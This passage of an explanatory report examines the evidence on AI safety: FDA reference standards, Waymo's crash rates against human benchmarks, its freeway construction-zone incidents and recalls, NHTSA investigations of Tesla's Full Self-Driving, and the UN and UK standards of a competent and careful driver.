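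The FDA accepts expert panels as a reference standard. Its guidance on software that detects disease in radiology images allows developers to use biopsies, follow-up examinations or clinicians' interpretations. In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI devices generally, the FDA asks developers to explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is.

An expert panel can provide strong evidence, as it did in the trial behind the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorised, in 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a retinal screening system on 900 patients in primary care. The experts worked at a separate reading centre and did not see the AI's answers. They also had wider photographs and detailed retinal scans that the AI did not receive, so they could detect disease that its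 images did not show. The system found 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others. Earlier studies had followed patients for years and linked the experts' grading scale to loss of sight, so the grades were a reasonable substitute for an outcome that would take too long to observe.

Utah could test prescription renewals in a similar way. Physicians independent of Doctronic would review the disputed cases and a random selection of approvals, using the full health record to decide whether to renew before they saw the AI's recommendation. Their decisions would show which problems the AI had missed because it lacked information. The state would still need to follow the patients, because physicians with the full record can also renew a drug that later does harm.

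## Automated cars in use: crash records, incidents and the human-driver standard

Crashes are easier to count than the delayed harm from an outdated prescription. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States have to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag opens, so researchers can compare the cars with human drivers over the same distance. This comparison covers the whole car, which usually combines learned and programmed parts, so it doesn't show how well any one part copies a driver.

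### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance. Its cars were in about 180, or 82% fewer. The table shows crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
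|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police records, and three choices matter most:

- **Roads.** They used crashes and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They left out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little to compare. They then gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.
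- **Reporting.** The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. The researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for this. They made no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes.
- **Severity.** They classified each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car, and ignored who was at fault.

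Without the reporting adjustment, the human injury rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. Crashes are more common late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages, so the researchers could not account for the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Researchers cannot directly calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the cars probably explains little of the gap. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

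The advantage also depends on the type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but were actually in 15. For rear-end crashes, the corresponding figures were 169 and 88. The published totals don't show how often the other driver ran into the Waymo car.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of crash reports that several companies had filed between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a person would normally have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate of such crashes was 68% below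 the human rate, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% below it.

The institute confirmed a large advantage for Waymo with a different method, though with fewer miles and some subjective decisions about which crashes to count. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the federal reporting system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so the institute could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The same system could do worse on other roads.

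### Why deaths need far more miles

Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately because its cars have not driven far enough. NHTSA estimated 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2024. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to about 3.3 deaths on average. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 4% chance (e^(−3.3)) of driving that far without a death, so even a record of no deaths would only just distinguish the fleet from human drivers.

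The table shows roughly how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate, at the 95% confidence level, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, if deaths occurred independently. Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers will be in some fatal crashes, and each death increases the distance needed.

| Fleet's death rate | Deaths in the record | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths at all | 0 | 250 million |
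| Half the human rate | 6 | 1 billion |
| 20% below the human rate | 56 | 5.8 billion |

This is only a rough guide for Waymo, because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. Quartz put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the cars covered about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, they would take more than three and a half years to reach a billion. Waymo will have changed its software many times by then, so the total would combine miles driven by old and new versions.

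### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones in 2026. In six events on two days in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events. It updated the software on 3,871 cars in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

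The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo changed the software again on 6 November to keep cars away from such lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

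On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

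Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless cars. One deals with closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the other deals with police officers directing traffic by hand, and that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Earlier recalls concerned school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)) and floods (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

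| Filed | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moved off while a school bus was still signalling traffic to stop | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not always stop | Interim measure |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update in June |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | None by 30 November; freeway driving suspended |
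| November 2026 | Did not always stay stopped for officers' hand signals | Software update on 6 November |

Waymo's remedy for cars passing stopped school buses is also in doubt. In November NHTSA began to examine why the cars had continued to do this, in most cases after Waymo had installed the update. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, are separately investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

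None of the official findings described here attributes a failure to imitation of human drivers. Imitation could have contributed to the freeway failures, since construction zones are rare in recorded driving and the planners in the work-zone simulations handled them badly. A car like Waymo's may enter a closed lane because its sensors miss the cones, its map lacks the closure, a programmed rule ranks one hazard above another, or a learned component proposes the wrong path. In its July filing, Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It did not specify whether people had programmed those priorities or the system had learned them.

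Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures, so its crash comparison would have missed all eleven even if the benchmark had included freeways. The instructors who failed the air traffic program Hawk objected to a similar error, in which nothing went wrong but safety depended on luck. Sharing software adds to the risk because the cars also share its weaknesses, whereas a tired driver who misreads some cones makes that mistake alone. Seven Waymo cars entered the construction area in May because they had the same weakness and met the same road layout.

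### Tesla's supervised and driverless cars

Tesla relies more heavily on recorded human driving. Its main automated-driving product is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road. Tesla describes the software as a neural network that learns from video collected by customers' cars and turns camera images directly into driving commands, much as NVIDIA's car did in 2016. The company has said it also uses a learned simulator for closed-loop tests and reinforcement learning, so FSD does not rely on behaviour cloning alone.

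To choose which driving to copy, Tesla staff graded the recordings and selected those in which people had handled a situation well, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. Musk told staff to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. This selection can remove bad driving but not a habit that good drivers share. Isaacson gives the example of stop signs, which more than 95% of people roll slowly past, although the law requires a complete stop.

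In October 2025 the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving software after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and entering lanes in the wrong direction. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a car entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a process that can end in a recall. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility.

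Tesla also runs driverless taxis. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, without prior government approval. NHTSA opened an audit the same day of the data behind Tesla's certification and its decisions that some standards do not apply to the car (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

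In October NHTSA also began to assess whether to grant a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the file lists no crashes or injuries (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). A system could learn to speed from human drivers, but the petition is not evidence that this happened.

Fatal crashes are also hard to interpret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more American cases in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on, but the federal records were redacted. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data also showed the assistance engaged when a car crossed a central reservation in New Jersey and killed a man, but that alone does not establish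 the cause. In another fatal crash, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

Tesla publishes how many miles its customers drive between crashes with FSD on, and compares the figure with national averages. The figure measures the software and the driver together, because the driver corrects some of the software's mistakes. Suppose the software makes an error that would cause a crash once every 50,000 miles, and drivers catch 99 of every 100 such errors. The cars would then crash once every 5 million miles, a hundredth of the rate without a driver. The supervision experiments give little reason to assume that drivers will always catch errors, but even drivers who miss some errors make the software look safer than it is.

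Drivers also choose when to turn FSD on, so its miles may come from easier roads or better weather than average. Tesla's cars are newer than most. Tesla counts a crash as serious when airbags or similar safety devices go off, while many statistics on human drivers count any crash the police recorded. A fair comparison would need driverless mileage, matched to human driving on the same roads and counting the same types of crash.

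### The competent and careful driver

A low crash rate alone doesn't show that a car is safe enough for the law. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules that require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The system doesn't have to drive like a human, so one that brakes earlier than any person would match recordings of human driving less closely but could meet the standard more easily.

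A manufacturer has to support its claim in three main ways:

1. It builds a safety case, a structured argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The argument lists the hazards the car may meet and links each claim to evidence, such as simulations and road tests.
2. It runs a safety management system, which covers how staff find hazards, approve software changes and respond to incidents. Auditors check that the company follows these procedures.
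3. It monitors the cars in service, reports serious events and corrects the problems it finds. This tests whether the assumptions in the safety case hold on real roads.

Engineers need a measurable version of "competent and careful", and for sudden hazards they use models of an attentive driver's reactions. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, includes such a model. When another car starts to cut in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

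Suppose the other car is travelling 40 km/h more slowly and keeps a constant speed. The gap shrinks as follows:

| Stage | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Recognising the risk and reacting (1.15 seconds) | 12.8 metres |
| Building up to full braking (0.6 seconds) | 6.2 metres |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 5.1 metres |
| Total | 24.1 metres |

If the gap is larger than about 24 metres when the other car begins to cut in, the model driver avoids a collision, so the automated car should too. If the gap is only 15 metres, the model driver crashes, so a crash by the automated car would not show that it had fallen below this standard. A machine that started braking after 0.2 seconds would need a gap of less than 14 metres, so a computer can outperform the model driver just by reacting faster.

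Waymo compares its system with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict, which is a higher standard than the average driver. In a separate study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

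These models describe how quickly a careful driver brakes once a hazard is obvious. They don't cover other parts of careful driving, such as recognising that cones close a lane or staying stopped after losing sight of an officer's hand. A car could therefore pass every cut-in test and still drive into a construction zone.

### What an average crash rate can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that a better average safety record does not excuse a machine that drives negligently. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes and an automated fleet causes 20 over the same distance. If five of those 20 happen because cars enter closed lanes where people are working, which careful drivers almost never do, the fleet is much safer on average but puts road workers at greater risk. A developer that fixed this error before anyone was hurt would also get no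 credit for it in the average.

The opposing argument is that the 80 crashes the fleet prevents would also have injured people. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled different dates for introducing automated cars and found that waiting for a nearly perfect system could lead to more deaths than deploying one slightly better than human drivers. This is a strong reason not to demand perfection, but a weaker reason to tolerate a known error, because a company can often stop the error without withdrawing the whole service, as Waymo did when it left the freeways and kept driving on city streets.

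Waymo's cars would also compare well with drivers who are much safer than average. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs. Careful drivers would need a rate more than 82% below the average to match Waymo's on the surface streets in its comparison.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British government must write safety principles intended to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer overall. A fleet that reduced total crashes by replacing dangerous drivers could fall short if it was less safe than careful drivers. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the system depends on further regulations and on the safety principles. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half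 of 2027, with a separate permit scheme for earlier pilots of driverless taxis and buses.
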